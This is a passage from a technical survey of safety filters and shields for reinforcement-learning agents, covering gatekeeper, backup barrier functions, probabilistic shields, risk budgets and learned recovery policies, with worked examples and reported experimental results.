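They prove that every state in the inactive set of model predictive shielding is also in gatekeeper's, provided T_max is at least Δ, because shielding tests the switching time T = Δ and gatekeeper tests it among others. The result for backup control barrier functions is slightly weaker. If the barrier filter is inactive at a state and at all nearby states in R, the learner can drive unmodified for a short time without leaving R, and the fallback can take over from wherever the learner ends up. Gatekeeper therefore has a valid switching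 time too. The argument doesn't cover states at the edge of the barrier filter's inactive set. It also guarantees only some positive switching time, which may be shorter than the smallest step a program searches.

Kim and colleagues then simulated two tasks. In the first, a robot must travel along a corridor to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to drive into a pocket in the side wall and wait. In the second, a car follows its lane on a five-lane road at 10 m/s. Its own lane is clear, but the fallback is to change to a lane further over, and another vehicle is driving in the lane between. The table gives the share of time each filter left the original controller in control, averaged over five trials per task with random starting conditions.

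| Filter | Corridor | Reached the goal in the corridor | Highway | Computing time per step in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.33 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.31 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.86 ms |

All three filters completed the highway task. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its computing time in the corridor to 1.30 ms without changing its behaviour.

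In the corridor, the barrier filter and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper waited for the obstacle to pass once, then let the robot leave because it could still switch to the fallback later. On the highway, the other two filters made the car start changing lanes although it could have driven straight on.

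Kim and colleagues call the cause "safety evaluation on backup". The filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would work after an action, not whether the original plan is safe. On the highway, the plan to stay in lane was safe throughout, but the backup manoeuvre had to cross an occupied lane. Gatekeeper reduces the problem by checking later switches to the backup, but doesn't remove it, because every plan still has to end with a backup that works. If T_max is too short or the search too coarse, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

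The percentages are weaker evidence than the theorems. Each task had only five trials, the highway obstacles had the same layout each time, and both tasks include situations in which switching later helps. Panagou, a co-author, also helped develop gatekeeper. The filtered controllers were fixed programs whose behaviour the monitor could predict for up to 10 seconds. An exploring learner would be harder to predict, which could reduce gatekeeper's advantage.

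### Getting more room from the same machine

A fallback with few manoeuvres limits what the learner can explore, just as the cart's gentler brakes did. If the fallback can only brake, the learner can't practise at speeds where only a swerve would avoid an obstacle, even if it could learn to swerve well. Improving the brakes or the backup controller can therefore allow more exploration than improving the monitor.

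Chen and colleagues measured how the choice of fallback affects the recoverable set in a lane-keeping problem small enough for the Hamilton-Jacobi method to find the largest possible safe set. Their first fallback steered back to the centre of the lane while holding a target speed, and its recoverable set was clearly smaller than the maximum. When they made the fallback slow to a stop and steer more aggressively, the set almost matched the maximum. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation took 37.3 seconds in advance for this three-variable car. The backup method needed no advance calculation and took about 5 ms per step for the car and about 33 ms for a 16-variable quadrotor, which was too complex for the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

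Simulation can slow training considerably, because the learner takes millions of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines model predictive shielding with a statistical model learned from data, and reports that the checks take up most of the training time if the monitor runs them at every step. A shorter horizon H would make the checks faster but would also shrink R.

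*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) avoids part of this trade-off by storing regions that earlier backup manoeuvres have shown to be safe. A new simulation can stop as soon as it reaches a stored region, because the same fallback is known to lead from there to S₀. With H = 2 s, the monitor can at first certify the cart only up to 4 m/s. Once it has stored a region around a safe stop from 4 m/s, it can certify the cart at 7 m/s if simulated braking brings the cart into that region within 2 seconds. The stored regions must meet conditions that prevent the system from leaving through their sides under the fallback. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method needed.

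In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) replace the single backup plan with many random ones. Their filter simulates the learner's action, then draws N random sequences of further actions. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter allows the learner's action and stores the safest sequence. Otherwise, the machine follows the sequence stored earlier.

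The guarantee limits needless interventions. If the filter intervenes, then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a share ε of the sequences it could have drawn were safe, as long as

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives N = 757. If a tenth of the possible sequences were safe, 757 independent draws would almost certainly include at least one of them. But the guarantee depends on how the filter draws its samples. If it rarely samples a swerve, it can intervene when a swerve would have worked and still meet the bound.

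Park and colleagues show how much the choice of sampler matters for a robot among obstacles. They tested the filter at every free position on a fine grid. The filter intervened at 4,672 positions with a sampler that spread its draws over several escape routes, and at 5,730 with one that concentrated on a single route. Taking ten times as many samples reduced these figures only to 4,549 and 5,601. In a full run with the single-route sampler, the robot got stuck before it reached its goal.

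They also applied the filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning to steer traffic through a crossing without signals. In 100 test cases each with three, four and five vehicles, the controller alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases, respectively. The filter prevented all of these collisions but intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, so at least 4, 9 and 23 of those cases would have ended without a collision anyway. With five vehicles, that was more than half of the cases in which the filter intervened.

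## Shields computed from a known model

If the safety model has a finite number of states, a computer can build a shield by checking every plan against everything the environment might do and working out in advance which actions to allow in each state. A filter that simulates backup manoeuvres, by contrast, checks only some plans. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents from earlier work on software that has to react to its surroundings.

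### From a rule to a game

Engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so a robot that must never be on the stairs has the rule G(not stairs). Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inflow valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With one-second steps, half of the valve rule is

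G( (open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed) )

In the technical sense, a rule is a safety rule if any violation of it can be seen in a finite record. An example is the rule that if a valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. "The tank must eventually fill up" is not a safety rule, because no finite record can prove that the tank will never fill.

A program translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that changes state based on what happens at each step. The valve's automaton tracks how recently the valve switched, and a forbidden switch sends it to an error state. The engineers also supply a rough model of the environment, which lists the possible results of each action but needs no probabilities. For example, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1.

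The computer combines the automaton and the model into a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any result the model permits. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

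The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 of its 100 litres, a limit computed from the game rather than written into the rule. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

In the terms used for backup controllers, the winning region is the recoverable set of the best fallback the model allows, so the shield never intervenes merely because one particular fallback would fail. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next.

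### Five states by hand

Suppose a robot works near a flight of stairs, and its wheels can slip on the ramp and the landing. Falling down the stairs is the only unsafe event.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait | Dock |
| Dock | Advance | Hall |
| Hall | Retreat | Dock |
| Hall | Advance | Ramp |
| Ramp | Retreat | Hall, or landing after a slip |
| Ramp | Advance | Landing |
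| Landing | Retreat | Ramp, or stairs after a slip |
| Landing | Advance | Stairs |

The computer works backwards from the stairs. It keeps a list of bad states and adds any state in which every action could lead to a state on the list. In the first round it adds the landing, because advancing leads to the stairs and retreating might. In the second round it adds the ramp, because both of its actions can lead to the landing. The hall stays off the list in the third round, because retreating from there always leads to the dock. The list then stops changing, so the winning region is the dock and the hall. Könighofer and colleagues note that the calculation time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

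The shield therefore allows both actions at the dock and only retreat in the hall. It never allows the robot to enter the ramp, even though a robot that turned back at once would fall only if it slipped twice in a row.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In the hall, the list has one action. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is forbidden.

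A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as input, which versions of several popular algorithms do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including a policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, the designer has to choose a replacement for each forbidden action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its preferred actions so that the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. The two kinds of shield also affect training differently, mainly through which action gets credit for the reward.

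### When every action carries some risk

The robot's shield did not depend on how likely a slip was. It would have kept the robot off the ramp even if the wheels slipped only once in a million attempts. If the hall floor could also be slippery, so that a retreating robot might slide onto the ramp, the hall would also count among the bad states and the robot could never leave the dock. If even waiting at the dock carried any risk, the winning region would be empty and no shield would exist.

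A probabilistic shield puts numbers on the slips. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s, which the agent achieves by acting as safely as it can from then on. The risk of an action is the average of V over its possible results:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The shield allows the action if this risk is at most some limit ε.

Suppose the robot slips in 10% of its retreats from the ramp or the landing. From the landing, retreating is safest, so V(landing) = 0.1 + 0.9 × V(ramp). From the ramp, V(ramp) = 0.1 × V(landing), because a robot that reaches the hall is safe. Solving these equations gives about 11% for the landing and 1.1% for the ramp. With a limit of 5%, the shield now lets the robot onto the ramp but stops it from advancing to the landing. If a slip takes it there anyway, no action meets the limit. The shield in Pranger and Könighofer (2026),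 *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, then allows only the least risky action, here retreating.

Könighofer and colleagues usually count only the risk within a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. An accident that has even a small fixed probability at every step will eventually happen, so an unlimited horizon would bring back the problem of absolute safety. In one of their simulations, a delivery drone flies among buildings in wind that has a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step, and the shield counts the risk over the next 20 steps. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it flew between them, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone.

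### Small risks that add up

Each of these decisions depends only on the present state, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses at each of four steps between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The limit for the whole run is also 10%, so a policy stays within the limit if it takes B at most once.

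The local shield allows B at the first step, because the agent could take A from then on and stay within the limit. The same reasoning applies at the second, third and fourth steps if the agent survives to reach them. An agent that always takes B therefore has a 34% chance of disaster, and the shield never intervenes. The robot has the same problem on its ramp. Each visit carries a 1.1% risk, so the total risk after five visits is 5.4%, above its limit of 5%.

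Könighofer and colleagues chose this rule knowingly. Banning B altogether would work in the example, but in general it can make the shield block every action even though safe policies exist. Counting past risks is conservative and harder to compute, and it restricts an agent for a danger that has already passed.

### Why a shield cannot promise both

For absolute safety, a shield can make every policy safe without interfering with any policy that was already safe. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, even with a perfect model and a full record of what has happened.

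The proof uses a model with five states, which can be pictured as a robot that leaves its starting point and enters a left room or a right room, each with a probability of 50%. In either room it can turn back, which is safe, or continue, which always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%.

A policy that continues in one room, whether left or right, and turns back in the other crashes half the time, so it meets the limit, but a policy that continues in both rooms always crashes.

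Suppose the robot is in the left room and tries to press on. If the shield blocks the move, it may be interfering with the safe policy that presses on only in that room. If the shield allows the move, it has to block pressing on in the right room, since otherwise the reckless policy would always crash. But that interferes with the safe policy that presses on only in the right room.

The limit is hard to enforce because it applies to all the ways a run could have gone, and the shield observes only one of them. When the robot is in the left room, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in the right one. If the agent supplied its complete policy before each run, a program could check it against the model, but a shield receives only one choice at a time.

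### Innocent or guilty

A shield must therefore rely on an assumption about the choices it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which treats the policy as safe until it is shown to be unsafe, and a pessimistic shield, which treats it as unsafe until it is shown to be safe. Both use the model's exact probabilities. Optimism and pessimism about unknown probabilities are a separate issue that arises when the agent has to estimate the model.

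The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It keeps a tally of the risk the agent has incurred, and allows a choice as long as the tally stays within the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable risk:

Σ Pr(path so far) × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it) ≤ limit − lowest risk at the start

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other path. It keeps a tally of how much safer than the worst case the agent has shown itself to be, and allows a risky choice only once that tally is large enough:

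Σ Pr(path so far) × (highest risk before the choice − highest risk after it) ≥ highest risk at the start − limit

Both sums have one term for each choice, including the one the agent is proposing. Each term is weighted by the probability that the run would get that far along this path.

Heck and colleagues give an example of a course with three stages. At each of the first two stages, the agent can take a harmless action or a risky one that fails with a probability of 10%. The third stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk for the course therefore ranges from 10% to 27.1%, depending on the agent's choices. The limit is 20%, and the agent's proposed policy chooses the risky and harmless actions with equal probability at the first stage.

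| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the rest | As safe as possible | As dangerous as possible |
| Total risk if the first action is risky | 19% | 27.1% |
| Total risk if the first action is harmless | 10% | 19% |
| Average with the coin | 14.5% | 23.05% |
| Tally | 4.5 points above the lowest risk | 4.05 points below the highest risk |
| Condition | At most 10 points | At least 7.1 points |
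| Decision | Allow | Block |

Whether it is right to block the coin depends on what the agent does at the second stage. If it takes the harmless action, its total risk is 14.5% and blocking the coin was unnecessary. If it takes the risky one, the total is 23.05%, which is over the limit.

The optimistic shield would not prevent that second risky action. The tally rises from 4.5 to 8.55 points if the coin led to the risky action at the first stage, and from 4.5 to 9 points if it led to the harmless one. Both totals are below 10, so the shield allows the risky action either way. Each tally leaves out the extra risk the agent takes on the other path. The error is larger in the two-room example, because the optimistic shield lets the robot continue in both rooms, so the robot always crashes despite a limit of 50%.

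The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. It guarantees only that at least one safe policy could have made the choices seen so far. The pessimistic shield does guarantee the limit, but it interferes with some safe policies. It can also allow an agent more risk later if the agent is cautious early. An agent that takes the harmless action at the first stage earns 8.1 points, more than the 7.1 it needs to take the risky action at the second stage, for a total risk of 19%.

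### Allowing as much as safety permits

The shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated fall between the two. They guarantee the limit but could not allow any more policies without breaking it. In the two-room example, one saturated shield lets the robot press on only in the left room, and another only in the right. A third lets it press on with up to 30% probability in the left room and up to 70% in the right. None of them allows everything the others do, so someone has to decide which policies are most important to allow.

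Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general method for computing one, so they approach one step by step. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of situations in which the agent would have chosen a different action. For each entry, they calculate the risk of the worst policy that the shield would allow with that entry added, and keep the entry if that risk is within the limit. If the log begins with pressing on in the left room, they add that entry and reject a later request to press on in the right room. The order matters because an early entry of little use can take up so much of the allowed risk that a later, more useful one is rejected.

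The shield can also start allowing more choices while the agent is running, provided that it changes only between episodes. It blocks a new risky choice the first time, then checks whether it can allow that choice from the next episode on. Checking immediately and letting the agent proceed if the choice passes would break the guarantee. Suppose chance sends the robot to the left room in its first episode. The shield checks pressing on there, finds a worst case of 50%, and allows it. If chance had sent the robot to the right room, the shield would have allowed pressing on there by the same calculation. The robot therefore crashes in its first episode whichever room it enters, even though each shield is safe by itself.

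### What the shields allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues tested these designs on a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that must serve requests, and two drone deliveries. The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The local shield evaluates each action by how much it adds to the lowest achievable risk.

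| Task and number of states | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Local shield | Grown between episodes | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Power management, 797 | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Smaller drone task, 1,859 | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
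| Larger drone task, about 87,000 | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

In the corridor, the agent met the limit without any shield, yet the absolute shield blocked 98% of its choices. The local shield never intervened in two of the four tasks, and the agent exceeded the limit in both. In the larger drone task, the local shield met the limit and allowed more choices than the safe designs did. A local rule can therefore work well, but its threshold does not guarantee this in advance.

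In these tests, the pessimistic shield was too conservative, and the optimistic one was no better than the local shield. The step-by-step shields did better, but they need data. Heck and colleagues built the logged versions from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, although most came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000. For an agent that acted at random in the smaller drone task, the logged shield and the absolute shield both allowed 72.2% of choices, presumably because a random agent rarely repeats the same history. A shield that used only the current state allowed 81.2%, at a risk of 2.7%. For the reward-seeking agent in the same task, however, ignoring history cut the share of allowed choices from 65.6% to 23.9%.

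### Letting the agent carry a risk budget

Another approach gives the agent a budget of risk and requires it to plan how to spend it. In Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each state comes with a number q, the highest probability of disaster that the agent may still run from there. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget q(s′) to every state that might follow, subject to two conditions:

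Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s)  and  q(s′) ≥ V(s′)

The average of the new budgets can't exceed the old budget, and each state's budget must be at least its lowest achievable risk, which is always 1 for an unsafe state.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, the 10% chance of disaster uses up 0.1 × 1, so its budget after survival must be zero and it can then take only A. If it takes A, it keeps the whole 0.1 for later. In the two-room example, a robot with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and may then press on only in the left. It can also assign 0.5 to each room and press on with 50% probability in either.

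This avoids the impossibility result by requiring the agent to commit to a budget for each room before it knows which one it will enter, so the shield no longer relies on a guess. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that stays within its budgets, and chooses actions using only the current state and budget, meets the limit both during and after training. They also show that finding the best safe policy reduces to finding the best policy inside the shield. The more accurate the estimates of V, the closer the reward comes to the best possible. The estimates must never be too low, or the agent could commit to a level of safety that it cannot achieve. The usual iterative calculation approaches V from below, so the method needs variants that produce upper bounds.

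A simpler budget limits the risk at each step. If the *RECREG* (2026) shield starts where its safe policy meets the overall limit ε, and the allowances for all steps add up to at most ε, the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For a limit of 10% over an endless run, the allowances could be 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which leaves almost no allowance for later exploration.

These budgets limit the probability of disaster. *ProSh* (2025) instead gives each state a budget of expected discounted cost, which is a weaker guarantee, but it does not require a known model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) also works without a known model, by making choices less likely the less safe they appear rather than blocking them.

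### How large a model the tools can handle

Pranger and Könighofer know of only one available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own program Tempest. Their 2026 extension, TempestPy, connects it to standard reinforcement-learning software. A user supplies a model, a safety rule and a risk limit, and the program calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. It can also treat some parts of the environment as random, such as a slippery floor, and others as hostile, such as an opponent who chases the agent.

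Building the model is still the hard part. Users normally have to write it in a special modelling language and write a function that matches each of the agent's observations to a state of the model. TempestPy does this automatically only for a family of small grid worlds. In one of these, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in.

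Tempest still lists every state individually, which, according to Pranger and Könighofer, restricts it to small state spaces. A few months earlier, Könighofer and colleagues had written that the best shielding methods handle environments with billions of states. Both statements can be true if the full environment has billions of states and the shield uses a much smaller model of it. Engineers can often leave out of the model everything that does not affect safety, such as the drone's destination or the temperature. The largest model in Heck and colleagues' tests had about 87,000 states. For that model, the shield that grows between episodes answered about 900 queries per second. No shield in the tests needed more than 500 MB of extra memory.

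Continuous machines exhaust this capacity quickly. For Chen and colleagues' 16-variable quadrotor, dividing each variable into only ten levels would give 10¹⁶ states.

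## Recovery policies that are learned

A shield needs a model of what can happen, and a backup filter needs a working fallback and an accurate simulation to check it with. For many robots, nobody can supply these. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk before learning can continue. But the robot has only camera images of the scene, and writing exact equations for such a scene is often impossible. The robot can instead learn from data how dangerous each action is and how to get away from danger.

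### Estimating the chance of an accident

Recovery RL trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an accident is after a given action. Let c be 1 if the state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. The critic Q should satisfy

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

An unsafe state scores 1, and any other state scores a discounted average of the scores that follow. Training moves the network's output for each recorded step towards the right-hand side, so high scores spread backwards from accidents to the actions that led to them. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that an accident ever happens, because an accident ends the episode.

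The monitor carries out the learner's action if Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. State-action pairs above ε form the recovery zone, where the fallback acts instead. The fallback is also learned, and is trained to lower Q. The critic evaluates the learner and fallback together, so the recovery zone can shrink as the fallback improves. Thananjeyan and colleagues record each step under the action the learner proposed, even when the fallback replaced it, so that the learner learns what its proposals lead to.

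As in a discounted cost budget, a discount factor below 1 makes distant accidents count for less. With γ = 0.9, an accident that is certain to happen in 12 steps scores 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If ε is 0.3, the monitor intervenes only when 11 steps are left, which is too late for a machine that needs 12 steps to stop.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, including one in which a robot pulls a block out of a group without toppling the others. Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. On a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images, it was three times better. These ratios do not mean that training was free of accidents. Safety is guaranteed only under extra assumptions, including known dynamics and a set of states that a controller can keep the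 system within despite disturbances. Otherwise, safety depends on the critic being right and on the fallback reducing the risk.

### Comparing the learner with the fallback

A fixed limit on Q causes trouble in states where even the fallback carries a risk above ε. The monitor then overrides every proposal, including actions no more dangerous than the fallback's own. Wagener and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2021 with an algorithm called SAILR. Let Q_F(s, a) be the chance of an accident if the learner takes action a and the fallback drives from then on, and let a_F be the action the fallback would take. The monitor intervenes if

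Q_F(s, a) − Q_F(s, a_F) > η

Suppose the fallback has a 3% chance of an accident from the current state, and the learner's proposed action would raise that chance to 3.2%. A fixed limit of 2% would block the action, but SAILR with η = 0.5% would allow it.

This rule also limits the total risk. Each action it allows adds at most η to the risk of using the fallback from the start, so after T steps the total is at most the fallback's own risk plus Tη. With η = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, the learner adds at most 10 percentage points. The bound holds for any learner, provided the estimates of Q_F are correct. SAILR treats an intervention as the end of the episode, so the learner loses any later reward and has an incentive to avoid triggering the monitor.

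### A critic with no accidents in its data

Both rules depend on a critic, which learns about danger from accidents. If the recorded data contain no accidents, c is 0 at every step, and a critic that outputs Q = 0 everywhere satisfies Recovery RL's equation with zero training error. With that critic, the monitor never intervenes.

Rare accidents cause a milder form of the same problem. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, a learner that tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no accident. The learner needs about 300 accident-free trials to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. A strict threshold therefore requires a lot of data about actions that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

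Recovery RL trains the critic and the fallback on recorded accidents before the learner starts. People can stage these accidents under supervision or take them from the robot's earlier tasks, and the recordings don't have to show the robot succeeding at the new task. This approach is reasonable for a robot arm that knocks over blocks, but much less attractive for a helicopter. It also does not cover accidents that nobody thought to stage.

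### Having the accidents in simulation

A simulator lets the critic learn from accidents that damage nothing. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, used one to train a humanoid robot with 29 joints to stay out of protected regions, such as the space around a person. The engineers supply a harm function h(s), which is positive when any part of the robot is inside a protected region and grows with the depth. The critic estimates the worst harm that will occur even if the robot acts as safely as possible after its next action:

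Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Recovery RL's critic learns only from whether an accident happened. FAITH's harm function also measures how far the robot is from a protected region, so its critic can learn from near misses.

A second network, the backup actor, searches for the least harmful action and so supplies the minimum in the formula. A third network, the filter, changes the learner's proposal a_L into an action a. Its training minimises

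‖a − a_L‖² + λ · max{ 0, Q(s, a) + δ }

where δ is a spare margin. If the proposal is safe by that margin, the best correction is none. If no action is safe, a large λ pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. With a perfect filter, a learner that trains through it can reach the best return that safety allows, but this result does not cover the learned filter.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained robot in 4,096 simulated walks near protected regions. It stayed out of them in 99.95% of the walks, compared with 80.37% for a robot without the filter, and earned 97% of the unfiltered robot's return. A conventional barrier filter based on a simplified model could match this safety rate, but its best return at that rate was about 8% lower.

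In a harder test, the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run. FAITH kept it out of the protected regions in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52% for the best conventional filter and 21.53% without a filter. FAITH's average return was 80, compared with 123 without a filter, because it often let the robot fall away from the region, which the test did not count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a physical robot but did not collect safety statistics.

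Their experiments also show that accidents alone do not provide enough data. FAITH sometimes gives the backup actor control during training, so that the critic also has data on attempts to escape. In a simple task where an object must stay between two boundaries, removing these runs reduced the average safety rate from 100% to 84%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates became unreliable for actions missing from its data.

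### Counting the unknown as dangerous

If no simulator exists, an algorithm can learn one and avoid situations where the learned simulator is unreliable. Dyna-SAuR, introduced in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), does this. It trains seven neural networks to predict the machine's next state. If the networks disagree about the result of an action, they have probably had too little data on it.

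Dyna-SAuR then trains a filter entirely within this learned simulation. The filter earns 1 point for each step on which the state is safe and the prediction is certain enough. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points for γ = 0.99. A run that lasts T steps has a discounted score of

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

so the score shows how long the filter can keep the machine safe and within known territory. A score of zero corresponds to about 69 steps. Entering unknown territory costs as much as an accident, so the filter can learn to avoid a region where the data contain no accidents.

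The filter narrows the range of actions the learner can take. If the learner can push a cart with a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right), the filter might allow only forces of 0.2 or more, so a proposed force of −0.5 becomes 0.2. Training also penalises the filter for narrowing the range more than necessary. The learner explores the real environment through the filter. The new data improve the seven networks, so the next filter can allow a wider range of actions.

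Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while driving to a target far outside its initial data. It reached the target region with at most one failure during training. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. It performed at least as well as the two competitors designed for safety, but worse than a method that ignored safety. On the walker, the known region grew less and performance stagnated, and they acknowledge that expanding the region in complex systems is a limitation. The filter also relies on agreement among seven networks, so it can't detect a mistake that all seven make.

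*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, also learns the dynamics but keeps a fallback that engineers have designed. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The monitor runs the model predictive shielding check on this model, and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of plausible states:

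(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ≤ z²

Here μ is the predicted state, Σ describes the uncertainty, and z is larger when the tolerated risk is smaller. The monitor accepts the action if every ellipsoid contains only safe states and the last one lies inside the fallback's invariant set. The ellipsoids are larger where data are sparse, so the monitor intervenes more often there.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee like RECREG's, in which the risks tolerated at each step add up to a limit on the total risk. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, except with a small probability δ, and that its predictions follow a normal distribution. They checked the shape of the distribution with 5,000 samples per step, and in the obstacle tasks most of the later steps failed the test for symmetry. Even passing would be weak evidence about the extremes, because at a tolerated risk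 of 1 in 100,000 per step, 5,000 samples contain on average only 0.05 of the events that matter.

By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test run on all ten tasks. It violated the constraints earlier in training, while the model's uncertainty estimates were still poor. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the fallback intervened at every step. The robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the learner never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such results to the quality of the fallback and the size of its invariant set, the two things their method does not learn.

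### Learning an extra fallback

A learned fallback can also supplement verified ones. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) starts with an exact model and several verified fallbacks, each with a small invariant set. Its algorithm, RLBUS, trains a neural network as an additional fallback and switches to a verified fallback when the machine reaches that verified fallback's invariant set. RLBUS extends backup control barrier functions, which adjust the learner's action according to how close a simulated backup manoeuvre comes to failing.

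The monitor calculates this margin, h_j(s), for each fallback j and takes the best result:

h(s) = max{ h₁(s), h₂(s), … }

The learner may visit states where h is at least zero, because at least one fallback works there. An untrained network usually has a negative h_j, which does not affect the maximum, h, as long as another fallback works. As the network improves, its h_j becomes positive in new states and the permitted region grows. The network's training reward is h_j. In practice, RLBUS uses a smooth approximation of h, with a margin to cover the error.

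Rabiee and Safari prove that the machine stays safe no matter how badly the network performs. The algorithm updates the network only between episodes, because an update during an episode could remove the only fallback that works in the machine's current state.

The test of RLBUS used a simulated pendulum with two verified fallbacks, one holding it upright and the other holding it horizontal. The reward was highest at an angle of 0.8 radians, between the two, where neither fallback could guarantee safety. After 100 episodes, the extra fallback had enlarged the permitted region to include that angle. The learner earned more reward than with the two original fallbacks alone and committed no safety violations during training. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, the experiment provides little evidence about more complex machines.

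### What the violation counts include

| Design | Given in advance | Learned, besides the task | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBUS | Exact dynamics, verified fallbacks and their invariant sets | An extra fallback | None on the pendulum |
| Gaussian-process shielding | A linear fallback, its invariant set, and limits on disturbances | The dynamics | Some early on, number not reported |
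| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure and initial data | The dynamics and the filter | At most one on the cart task, after the initial data |
| FAITH | A harm function and a simulator | The critic, backup actor and filter | Not reported, in simulation |

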